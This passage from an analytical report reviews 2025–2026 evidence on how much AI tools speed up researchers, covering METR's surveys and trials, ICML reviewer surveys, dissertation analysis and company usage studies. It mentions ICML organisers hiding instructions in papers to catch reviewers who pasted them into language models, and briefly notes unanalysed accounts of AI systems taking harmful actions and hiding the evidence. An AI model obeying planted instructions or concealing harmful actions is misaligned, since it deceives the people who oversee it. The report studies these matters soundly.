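Practice with the tools may partly explain the larger reported gains, but people also use a tool more when it suits their work, and someone who has rearranged their working day around agents has some reason to believe that it was worth it. Experience here means experience with AI tools, so the result doesn't show whether junior or senior researchers gain more.

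METR does not compare the 71 researchers, the 129 academics and PhD students, and the 87 engineers when it discusses these differences. The typical researcher's answer could be well below the median for the whole sample. For example, if the median is 2, at least 175 of the 349 respondents answered 2 or more. In the extreme case where all 149 engineers, founders, managers and others did so, only 26 of the 200 researchers and academics would need to have answered 2 or more.

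Figures for each occupation would also be much less precise. Even if METR had drawn the 71 researchers at random, their median could easily fall between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of all such researchers. For the full sample of 349, the range would be about the 45th to the 55th. Neither range accounts for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

### Why METR's own staff reported the least

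Of all the subgroups that METR studied, its own employees reported the smallest gains in value. METR offers four possible reasons.

METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave lower answers than other respondents because they know about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and adjusted their answers to be closer to the truth. They may instead have overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of work from other respondents, or have less freedom to move towards the work where AI is most valuable.

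Other evidence from METR makes it unlikely that agents were of little use to its staff. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven technical employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that they finished the assisted tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times faster. The analyst thought their true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because doing a task ten times faster doesn't always create ten times as much value. If METR's staff generally thought this way, they would give low answers to a question about value even in a month when agents had saved them a lot of time.

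Response rates may also explain part of the difference between METR's staff and the other respondents. METR's employees and their contacts were far more likely to reply than the strangers it emailed, so the staff sample probably includes more people with no strong feelings about AI. Enthusiasts could have raised the other respondents' figures, even if METR's staff are otherwise typical.

Surveyors could test whether knowing about past overestimates changes respondents' answers by showing METR's earlier results to a random half of them before asking the questions. If that half gave lower answers, it would confirm that the knowledge matters, but someone would have to measure the work itself to find out which half was right.

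### How consistent the answers were

METR describes the answers as broadly consistent. The value measures were moderately correlated, so people who gave a high answer to one value question tended to give high answers to the others. METR didn't expect a perfect match because the questions were about slightly different things. It also notes that respondents might have guessed that it would compare their answers and adjusted them to agree.

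To find careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for suspicious patterns and removed anyone with more than five points. This excluded 10 of the original 359 respondents (3%).

| Pattern | Points |
|---|---|
| One measure shows that AI reduced the person's speed or value, and another shows a clear gain | 3, or 6 if the conflict is severe |
| More experience with agents than with language models of any kind | 3 |
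| The same share of time for every activity | 2 |
| Multipliers from the months and fraction questions differ by a factor of 2 | 1, or 2 from a factor of 4 |
| Multipliers from the copies and fraction questions differ by a factor of 3 | 1, or 2 from a factor of 10 |
| Shares of working time add up to at least 150% | 1, or 2 from 300% |
| The value estimate falls from one date to a later one | 1 for each pair of dates, or 2 if it halves |

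This filter is lenient. Someone whose three value answers gave multipliers of 2, 2 and 8 would get three points and stay in the sample. Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common fault by far was an impossible division of working time. This suggests haste or tiredness more than confusion about AI, and many participants complained of fatigue. The low number of removals shows only that few people answered nonsensically throughout, not that most gave consistent answers.

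Penalising a falling estimate is questionable, because a respondent may really have got less from AI in 2026 than in 2025, perhaps after changing jobs, or may expect the gains to fade. Treating these answers as signs of poor data favours respondents who describe steady progress. METR reports that the 2027 forecast rises somewhat under very strict filters, as would be expected if those filters remove pessimists. The published figures exclude only 10 people, so the effect on them must be small.

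Most of the main results hardly change when METR makes the filter stricter or looser. The exception is the median speed uplift of 3, which is close to a boundary between common answers, so removing a few people can shift it. Comparisons that depend on that exact figure are therefore less reliable.

METR also asked respondents how they divided their time between activities and how much they used AI for each, which would allow a stricter test. A person who claims a speed uplift of 3 but uses AI for only a fifth of the working week must work 11 times as fast during that fifth, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. METR mentions that it could still run a check along these lines.

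### Seven claims of a tenfold gain

Seven respondents answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR read everything they had written about their work and, where it could, looked at what they had produced.

METR found public work done with AI for two of them. It is confident that both overstated their gains, or at least that their public work doesn't show such a large increase in value. Two others made claims about their agents' abilities that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this person's speed or output had increased more than the value of their work. The remaining two had written too little for METR to judge.

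METR therefore could not confirm any of the seven claims. It acknowledges that its review was informal and left much room for reviewer bias. Valuable work can also stay hidden inside a company. The seven people's answers have almost no effect on the medians but affect the mean more. If all seven answered 10 when their true uplift was 2, the mean of the 349 answers would be 0.16 too high.

The review also suggests a more troubling possibility, that respondents with less extreme answers may have overstated them too. Nobody will investigate an answer of 2 when the truth is 1.3, because it doesn't stand out as an answer of 10 does. METR considers averages as high as the survey's believable, but thinks respondents might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

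### What people would pay to keep AI

If AI really doubles the value of people's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. When METR asked, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month.

In a simple case, a self-employed programmer keeps everything she earns and has a value uplift of 2. Losing AI would halve her income for the month, so she should be willing to pay up to 50% of it to keep it. A payment of 29% corresponds to an uplift of 1 / (1 − 0.29), or about 1.4, the lower end of the survey's range.

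METR considers this close match weak evidence because most respondents are employees, and their employers receive most of the benefit when they produce more. An employee on a fixed salary might pay nothing for the tools, however useful they are, or might pay a lot to avoid tedious work or falling behind colleagues. An extra dollar also matters less to people on high incomes, which makes it harder to infer the value of their work from what they would pay.

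The salaries are also uncertain. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base pay from their employer and location, and checked only some of the estimates. The amounts people offered to pay were hypothetical and varied enormously, and some exceeded the person's entire estimated wage.

METR would prefer to make the choice real by taking away some participants' AI tools for a month, with a known probability. It would also ask employers what they would pay, and ask workers what they would give up to keep other useful tools, such as the internet or a calendar system. If workers said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep a calendar system, their answers about AI would mean very little.

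### METR's advice to AI companies

METR hopes that frontier AI companies will run similar surveys and that someone will ask staff at several of them the same questions, so that the answers can be compared. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's own investigators later reviewed employee surveys at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen staff members between August and October 2026.

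METR would shorten its questionnaire next time. It hasn't yet analysed some of the answers, including accounts of AI systems that took harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. It tells companies to make sure they have enough respondents. Having too few was one of the faults METR (2026) found with Anthropic's poll of sixteen.

METR's main advice is to define the quantity that the survey is supposed to estimate, and to ask about value instead of speed. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been reporting how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. It believes its own value questions would be considerably more informative. But those questions gave different results, so defining the quantity isn't enough by itself, and a company would be better off using more than one version and publishing the results of each.

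METR also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity inside the company, how much more value employees produce with AI. These people are closer to decisions about how much to spend on AI tools, and METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased. A manager can also see whether a faster engineer is helping the team or just adding to the code waiting for review. But managers may not know which results depended on AI, and a manager who has approved a large AI budget has a reason to think it was well spent. The 48 founders and managers in METR's survey answered questions about their own work, so the survey can't show whether managers judge their employees' gains better than the employees do.

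## 2025 and 2026: academic researchers, in surveys and usage logs

METR surveyed academics and engineers together but did not compare their answers. Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked people who publish in computing about their own use of language models, but asked for little detail about time saved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have studied how scientists use AI, partly from their own usage logs. The companies report more productivity figures, but most combine computer scientists with biologists, physicists and others.

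### Reviewers at a machine learning conference

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest. In 2026 it received 24,661 papers, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and 17,886 people reviewed them. That July, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them. The survey received 1,486 usable responses, from about 7% of the people who had served in these roles.

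The conference had two policies on language models. The conservative policy banned any use of them in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. When the organisers asked reviewers which policy they preferred, half said either was acceptable, a third wanted the permissive one and a sixth wanted the ban.

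Of the respondents who reviewed under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used a language model. The most common reported uses were polishing text they had written (73.8%), understanding the paper (66.5%) and reviewing related work (37.5%). People who had asked for the permissive policy were more likely to work under it, so the 91.5% probably overstates how many ICML reviewers would use a language model if all were allowed to.

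Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it did not allow. They often cited their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

Surveyors can rarely check admissions like these, but ICML's organisers and Kim and colleagues had two other sources of evidence about the reviewers covered by the ban.

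| Evidence | Result for reviewers under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | About 1.5% of reviews flagged |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers reported using a model |
| Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text | 41% of reviews by people who had asked for the ban, and 53% of reviews by people who had accepted either policy, classed as AI-generated or mixed |

The organisers had hidden instructions in each paper for any language model reading it to include two phrases in its output. This caught only reviewers who uploaded the paper to a model and kept the phrases in their review. As a penalty, the organisers rejected 497 submissions from 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers.

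The survey figure is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues excluded the people who had been caught, and others may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. The Pangram figures may be too high, because detectors often label human writing as AI-generated if a model has polished it, and the ban excused accidental use through tools such as grammar checkers. The true share was probably between a quarter and a half, so self-reports may have missed up to half of the forbidden use.

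Under the permissive policy, by contrast, Pangram detected less use than respondents reported. It classed about 65% of reviews in a randomly assigned group as AI-generated or mixed, while 91.5% of respondents reported using a model. A detector can't identify a model's help when a reviewer asks it to explain a proof and then writes the review alone. Surveys are therefore better than text analysis for measuring permitted uses, especially reading.

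Reviewers who used language models generally said they spent less time and wrote better reviews. Kim and colleagues could test the claim about quality because the organisers had moved a random tenth of the papers that allowed the permissive policy to the ban. Reviews of the papers left under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The acceptance rates were almost identical, at 26.5% and 27.0%. Kim and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to different policies, and found no difference in quality.

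These results compare policies rather than reviewers with and without AI, and many of those under the ban used a model. The difference in policy still changed behaviour, so a large effect on quality should have been visible. The trial did not measure reviewing time, and the reported time savings remain untested.

### Software engineering researchers

Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, asked software engineering researchers about using generative AI in all parts of their work. These researchers study how people build software, and many now both use and study AI coding tools. The team emailed researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals between 2023 and 2025, and collected 457 responses between June and September 2025.

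The team reports that 74% of respondents used generative AI for research. This figure seems to come from dividing the 339 users by all 457 respondents, including some whose use the team could not classify. Of the 412 people it did classify, 82% used AI for research, 11% used it only for other purposes and 7% did not use it.

Adoption fell with seniority.

| Career stage | Respondents | Used generative AI for research |
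|---|---|---|
| Early | 105 | 86% |
| Middle | 80 | 79% |
| Advanced | 62 | 66% |

In a random sample of this size, a 20-point gap between the early and advanced groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues found no significant difference in use by experience in early 2024, but they asked how often people used language models, across all academic fields. The newer survey is better evidence about computing, although only about 250 respondents gave their career stage and the team did not check whether country or type of research explained the gap. Use did vary by region, with 93% of respondents in Asia using AI for research, compared with 73% in Europe.

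Of the 20 respondents who worked for companies, 75% used AI for research, compared with 78% of the 221 at universities. Twenty people are too few to detect anything but a very large difference, and software engineering researchers at an ordinary company may have little in common with staff at a frontier AI company.

Respondents used AI most for writing and presenting their work, followed by setting goals and designing studies. They used it less for collecting, processing and analysing data, although people who mine large datasets, such as records of software projects, used it more than others at every stage. In their comments, some said they asked a model for a quick overview of a topic or for help finding related papers. One used it "not for initial brainstorming, but to refine ideas".

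By the summer of 2025, more than half (55%) of the software engineering researchers surveyed felt pressure to use and learn about generative AI to stay relevant, and 58% felt pressure to connect their research to it or to work with AI researchers. Some said that funders and reviewers now expected it, and one feared that the field had become "a second-class AI community". This pressure gave some researchers a reason to exaggerate their use of AI, whereas a respondent to the 2024 survey had named shame as a reason to hide it.

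Respondents commonly perceived productivity gains, among other benefits, but the team did not ask how large the gains were. Respondents' main concerns were incorrect output, bias and unclear rules. Coding agents were still new in the summer of 2025, so the low figures for data analysis may already be out of date.

*Investigating the Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research and Coding* (LLM-ARCo), a survey that began in March 2026, should provide more recent answers about code. It is open to researchers in any field who have a bachelor's degree and at least one published paper in English. It takes about 15 minutes, and ten participants win a €50 voucher. One of the organisers invited researchers on a language processing mailing list to take part and to pass the invitation on to colleagues. The sample may therefore include many people who study language models, and because the invitation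 can be forwarded, nobody will be able to calculate a response rate. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Dissertations written partly by AI

Writing is the easiest use for outsiders to check. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI-generated writing before 2023, but 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026 contained it. It was more common among students from countries where English is not the main language and among those at lower-ranked programmes.

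Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, so at most about one in six students whose dissertations contained AI-generated text disclosed using it. The 29% figure covers all subjects together, not computer science alone. It also counts only text that a model appears to have written, so the share of students who used a model at all should be higher.

Gross and colleagues also compared graduates of the same programme and year. Those with AI-generated text in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Relying on a model may have left some students less prepared for research, but students already planning to leave academia had less reason to work on their academic writing. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

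### What scientists asked ChatGPT

In November 2026, OpenAI published the study of ChatGPT users by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (a different Liao from the lead author of the 2024 survey). They sorted more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 academic scientists by task, and compared seven fields, including computer science, and three age groups. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor.

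*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, puts reading and learning at 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing and communication at 27%. These shares are averages across all seven fields, and computer scientists probably write more code and less prose than the typical participant.

OpenAI also found that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This measures adoption with a very low threshold, since three messages about ideas were enough to count. That is less than 1% of the roughly 320 research messages each scientist sent on average.

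In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked the model to improve an idea they already had. In about 35% they asked for help with a specific question they had, and in about 23% they asked the model to propose a research question. Liao, Shan and Chatterji note that scientists often let the model suggest what to investigate while they were still exploring, but usually supplied the idea once they were working on a specific question.

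*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays reactions that *Nature* collected from outside researchers. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that scientists who take ideas from AI will concentrate on the same popular topics. Chris Liao acknowledged that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers, or what effect they have.

More than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. This also troubled Bik, because many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review. The figure is hard to compare with the 91.5% at ICML because all of ICML's respondents had helped to review papers, while some of OpenAI's participants may not have reviewed any during the study. A program that sorts messages may also fail to distinguish a confidential paper under review from a colleague's draft.

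To protect the scientists' privacy, no one at OpenAI read the messages, so nobody could check the program's classifications by hand.

### Nearly twice as fast, with time lost to checking

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that work of the same quality would have taken them about 1.9 times as long without AI. Across eight activities, the ratio ranged from 1.35 for administration to 2.83 for research code, and it was about 2 for developing ideas.

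These are estimates of speed uplift and, like the answers to METR's speed question, probably overstate the gain in value.

The figures suggest that people who program a lot would report larger gains overall. Suppose a computer scientist using AI now spends half of her time on code and half on administration, and the average ratios apply to her. Without AI, the same work would take 0.5 × 2.83 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 2.09 times as long. But OpenAI's coding figure comes from scientists in many fields, and a biologist who struggles with programming may gain more from AI than a computer scientist who programs easily.

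When OpenAI asked about difficulties, the most common complaint was the time needed to check and correct the model's output, which 45.4% of respondents named. The logs support this, since scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. The share was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Some of these follow-ups are ordinary collaboration, like asking a colleague for a second draft, and the logs don't include checks that scientists made outside ChatGPT.

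The estimates would be noticeably too high if scientists forgot some of the time they spent checking the AI's work. If a scientist estimates that a task takes five hours with AI and nine and a half without it, the ratio is 1.9. If that estimate leaves out an hour of checking, the correct ratio is 9.5/6, or about 1.6. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

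Almost all respondents (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), OpenAI asked them how long a discovery that would take ten years without AI would take with it. An answer of nine years would presumably have counted towards the 98%. Half answered four to seven years, and about 22% answered three years or less.

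According to 智东西, 28% of respondents in computing expected the discovery within three years, compared with 31% in mathematics and statistics and 10% in engineering. The groups must have been small. If the 250 people who answered were spread evenly over seven fields, 28% would be ten computer scientists and 10% would be three or four engineers. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, though it makes sense that people whose work is mostly digital would be more optimistic.

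### Who signed up for free access

OpenAI recruited these scientists through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which it launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme gives researchers at selected academic institutions free access to its best models. Scientists therefore had to be at an eligible institution and want the product enough to apply. The survey covered only about one in seven of the people whose messages OpenAI analysed.

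EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI awarded places in the pilot by lottery. The lottery makes the winners similar to the applicants who lost, but not to scientists who never applied. Someone who had tried ChatGPT and found it useless had no reason to enter. The pilot also offered ChatGPT Pro, an expensive plan with high usage limits, so participants could use the models more freely than colleagues on cheaper plans.

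OpenAI could have used the lottery for a much stronger study by also surveying the losing applicants and comparing their output with the winners' a year later. Many of the losers would have paid for ChatGPT or used another company's model, so the comparison would have measured the effect of free access rather than of AI itself. It would still have been more convincing than asking winners to imagine their work without AI. After feedback from researchers, OpenAI will award the next round of places in order of application, so the opportunity will not recur soon.

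OpenAI has an interest in the results. It published the study while announcing that it would double the programme's target to 200,000 researchers. Many of them may later pay for the product or persuade their universities to pay for it. OpenAI says that, by default, it doesn't train its models on the data these researchers share.

### Google's seven hours

Google's survey, by Codreanu and colleagues, has the lowest estimate among the company studies, a saving of nearly seven hours a week. Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week and spends them on more research does work that would have taken 47 hours without AI, a speed uplift of about 1.18.

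This is much less than the 1.9 in OpenAI's survey, which would mean 36 hours saved if it applied to a whole forty-hour week. The two results are consistent if OpenAI's respondents were thinking only of the work they did with AI. Someone who spends eight hours a week on such work, and would need 1.9 times as long without AI, saves about seven hours. A claim that AI makes scientists "twice as fast" could therefore mean that they do everything twice as fast or that they work less than 20% faster overall.

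Nearly half of Google's respondents used AI every day, and they put most of the time they saved back into research. They used specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as coding assistants. The questions about "AI" therefore covered more than language models, and other tools may have saved some of the seven hours.

Codreanu and colleagues report a shift towards safer research questions, as well as the growing backlog of untested hypotheses and the need to check AI output. They link the backlog to physical experiments, which most computer scientists don't run. Machine learning researchers might have a similar backlog of hypotheses waiting for computing time, but the figures combine all disciplines, so they can't show whether this is happening.

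Google also analysed about 15 million interactions with Gemini, its language model. Scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of use than of employment, and scientists used Gemini mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Google has a commercial interest in the finding that the two kinds of product complement each other, because it sells Gemini and its subsidiary Google DeepMind makes some of the specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues did, however, discuss the backlog and the need for checking prominently in their summary.

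### Computer science in Anthropic's logs

Among the company studies, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) has the most detailed figures on computer science. It covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, 78,135 of them in Claude Code and the rest in Anthropic's general-purpose products. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives these shares.

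| Subject | Share of the world's researchers | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.3% | 11.9% | 32.7% |
| AI and machine learning | 1.2% | 5.0% | 15.2% |

In the general products, AI researchers account for about four times as many sessions per person as the average researcher, and in Claude Code about thirteen times as many. Anthropic classified each session by research topic rather than tool, so a biologist's analysis script counts as biology. In early 2024, a survey by Liao, Antoniak and colleagues found that computer scientists used language models no more than other researchers did, but it left out programming. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the survey may have missed much of computer scientists' use as a result.

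As with the logs of Anthropic's own staff, a few heavy users can account for many of the sessions. Anthropic included only individual plans, so researchers who use Claude through a university or company licence are missing. It also left out automated calls to Claude Code, which AI researchers may make more often than anyone else. Because Anthropic identified research sessions by their content, some probably came from company researchers or amateurs rather than academics.

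A language model assigned the subjects. Anthropic tested the model on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, and it chose the right field in 83% of cases, the right subfield in 74% and the right task in 69%. Such errors matter most for small subjects. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of all other sessions as machine learning, those sessions would make up about a fifth of machine learning's 5.0% share in the general products. Machine learning's 15.2% share in Claude Code is too large for such errors to explain.

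### Why the studies disagree about the main task

OpenAI found that researchers used language models mostly for reading and writing, while Anthropic found that data analysis was the most common use. Anthropic also compared its logs with the time researchers spend on each type of task. The figures cover researchers in all fields.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
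|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Differences between the companies' products explain part of the disagreement. People open Claude Code to work with files and programs, so they naturally use it for more analysis than a chat window. In Anthropic's general products, writing was almost as common as data analysis, and drafting a manuscript was the most common single task.

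The method of counting also affects the results. OpenAI calculated each scientist's shares and then averaged them across scientists, so everyone had equal weight. Anthropic counted sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. If one scientist sends 10 messages, all about writing, and another sends 90, all about code, writing averages 50% per scientist but makes up only 10% of all messages.

Researchers' use of language models for data analysis may also have grown. Analysis and calculations were scientists' least common use of ChatGPT in a report OpenAI published in January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). Software engineering researchers had reported much the same in the summer of 2025. Coding agents improved quickly in the following year, which would explain a shift towards analysis, but no study has followed the same researchers over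 time using the same categories.

Writing was at or near the top of the list of uses in the 2024 survey, among software engineering researchers, among ICML reviewers and in both companies' logs. Self-reports and logs match less closely on ideas. Anthropic surveyed 528 researchers, who ranked finding ideas and gathering data as the most important activities for their results, yet both were uncommon in its logs. OpenAI's figure of 68% looks different only because it counts everyone who has ever discussed ideas with a model. Most scientists have done so, but these discussions are a small part of their use.

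### Anthropic's scenarios for computer science

To explain why researchers use Claude for some tasks and not others, Anthropic had a language model score how well AI could in theory perform each task. Researchers used Claude two to four times as much, relative to the time the tasks take, for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks. They hardly used it for the lowest fifth, which contains most of the physical work.

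Anthropic then put estimates like these into an economic model to calculate how much faster research could go. With AI's current abilities, output in computer science and statistics would roughly double. If AI fully automated every stage that isn't physical, output would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not forecasts.

Under the simple bottleneck formula, if everything except physical work took no time, the higher figure, a fifteenfold gain, would mean that physical work was originally about 7% of the total. Computer science does well in this scenario because it involves so little laboratory or field work.

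How much faster AI research goes in a scenario depends heavily on the assumed limits on computing power. If researchers originally spent a third of their time waiting for experiments, and AI made everything else instantaneous, research would go three times faster, not fifteen. Researchers could work on other projects during some of the wait, but those would need chips too.

The scenarios also cover research output, not a professor's whole job. In the data Anthropic used, teaching, refereeing and other work outside research take up 63.4% of researchers' time. If the remaining 36.6% went twice as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.22 times as fast.

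Even the doubling under current abilities comes from Anthropic's model of two fields, not from a measurement. It is close to the 1.9 that OpenAI's respondents reported, but that figure is an average of personal estimates across many fields. Anthropic sells Claude to researchers and offers a version called Claude Science, so it benefits if they believe that a doubling is already possible.

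## From reported gains to measured acceleration, 2025 to 2026

Most survey answers depend on respondents' guesses about how their work would have gone without AI, and measurements can replace some of that guessing. Experimenters have timed people on single tasks, and in the autumn of 2026 METR examined how fast one company's models were improving. An individual researcher's output falls between these two scales and is harder to measure, though code counts and hiring records give some evidence.

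### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed AI had shortened them by 20%.

The slowdown is now a historical result, because few developers used coding agents at the time. It was also uncertain even for the tools of early 2025. METR's confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and a reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, argues that the real uncertainty was much wider. If the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects in medicine and economics do, a repeat could have found developers using AI taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The reanalysis estimates a 66% to 79% probability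 that AI slowed developers down on average.

The gap between the effect developers believed AI had and the measured effect matters more for surveys. These developers had each done about fifteen tasks, some with AI and some without, yet as a group they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

There is little reason to expect that respondents to METR's 2026 survey misjudged their gains by the same factor as the developers did in 2025. The error could have shrunk or grown, because the developers were judging a small effect on tasks they mostly did themselves, while someone who watches an agent finish a day's work in an hour is judging a large one. If the error were still a factor of about 1.5 (119/80), correcting for it would reduce the survey's median speed uplift from 3 to 2 and its median value uplift from 1.4–2 to roughly 0.9–1.3.

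### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) published the results the following February, with data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
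| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers had gone from losing time with AI to working about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.82). Both of the later intervals include zero, though, and METR also considers the estimates unreliable because of selection in who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and those who joined held back some tasks. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

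A few such omissions can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Together they take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speed uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no effect.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part for reasons unrelated to AI. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the number of tests or amount of documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two sets of tasks did not always produce equivalent work.

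A developer's refusal to work without AI suggests that they believe it helps them. One participant compared going back to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers may also have simply come to find unaided programming unpleasant. The developers in the first trial were confident in AI's benefits too, so belief alone doesn't establish that the gains were real. METR's inference that the missing people and tasks had above-average gains is plausible but needs some support from outside the trial, and the speed of agents on long coding tasks provides some.

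### Two models on the same research task

If the experimenters choose the task, nobody can hold back the work where AI helps most. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap version of such an experiment. For example, experimenters could time someone using the newest agent to write a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take an unaided programmer 80 hours. Testing a new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. The 80 hours is an estimate, though, so the result still depends on a guess about how long the work would take without AI.

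In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud avoided that guess by dropping the condition without AI. Their pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same small piece of real AI engineering, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

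That figure is a ratio between two uplifts and doesn't determine either one. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.8 of their unaided speed, Fable 5 brings them to 1.44. The pilot would find 1.8 in both cases. In nearly all staff surveys, surveyors ask about AI compared with no AI, so the pilot can't confirm the answers. It could check answers about how much faster the newer model makes people than the older one, but surveyors rarely ask about that.

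Participants have much less reason to refuse this design, because both groups get a capable model. METR could also repeat it with each new model and multiply the ratios together to track growth over several years. But this would eventually stop working on any one task. Once people can get the script close to its fastest possible speed with any of the models, the ratio falls towards 1, however much better the newest model is at other work.

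Making a script faster also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can time the result. In November 2026 METR updated its measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete, adding tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A researcher who does a lot of work that calls for judgement will probably gain less than the pilot's 1.8 from moving to the newer model.

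### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks from its own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

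The effect on a researcher's time depends on what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher does the whole task by hand after a failure, the expected time is half an hour plus the failure rate times three hours.

| Tasks | Success rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
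| Two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% | 2.81 hours | 1.07 |
| Two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.42 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.13 hours | 2.65 |

Under these assumptions, the doubling of the success rate between March and October raised the speed-up from almost nothing to about 40%. Survey answers could therefore rise quickly within a year even if respondents judged their own productivity perfectly. The calculation probably undervalues failed attempts, which often leave something usable. It may also overestimate the success rate across all of researchers' work, because they choose which tasks to hand over and the rate is likely to be lower on the rest.

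Agent activity has grown much larger than these speed-ups. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than that, but it actually provides this AI use, whereas METR's respondents only said they would give up salary. This suggests that OpenAI expects a large return. In September it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

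### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

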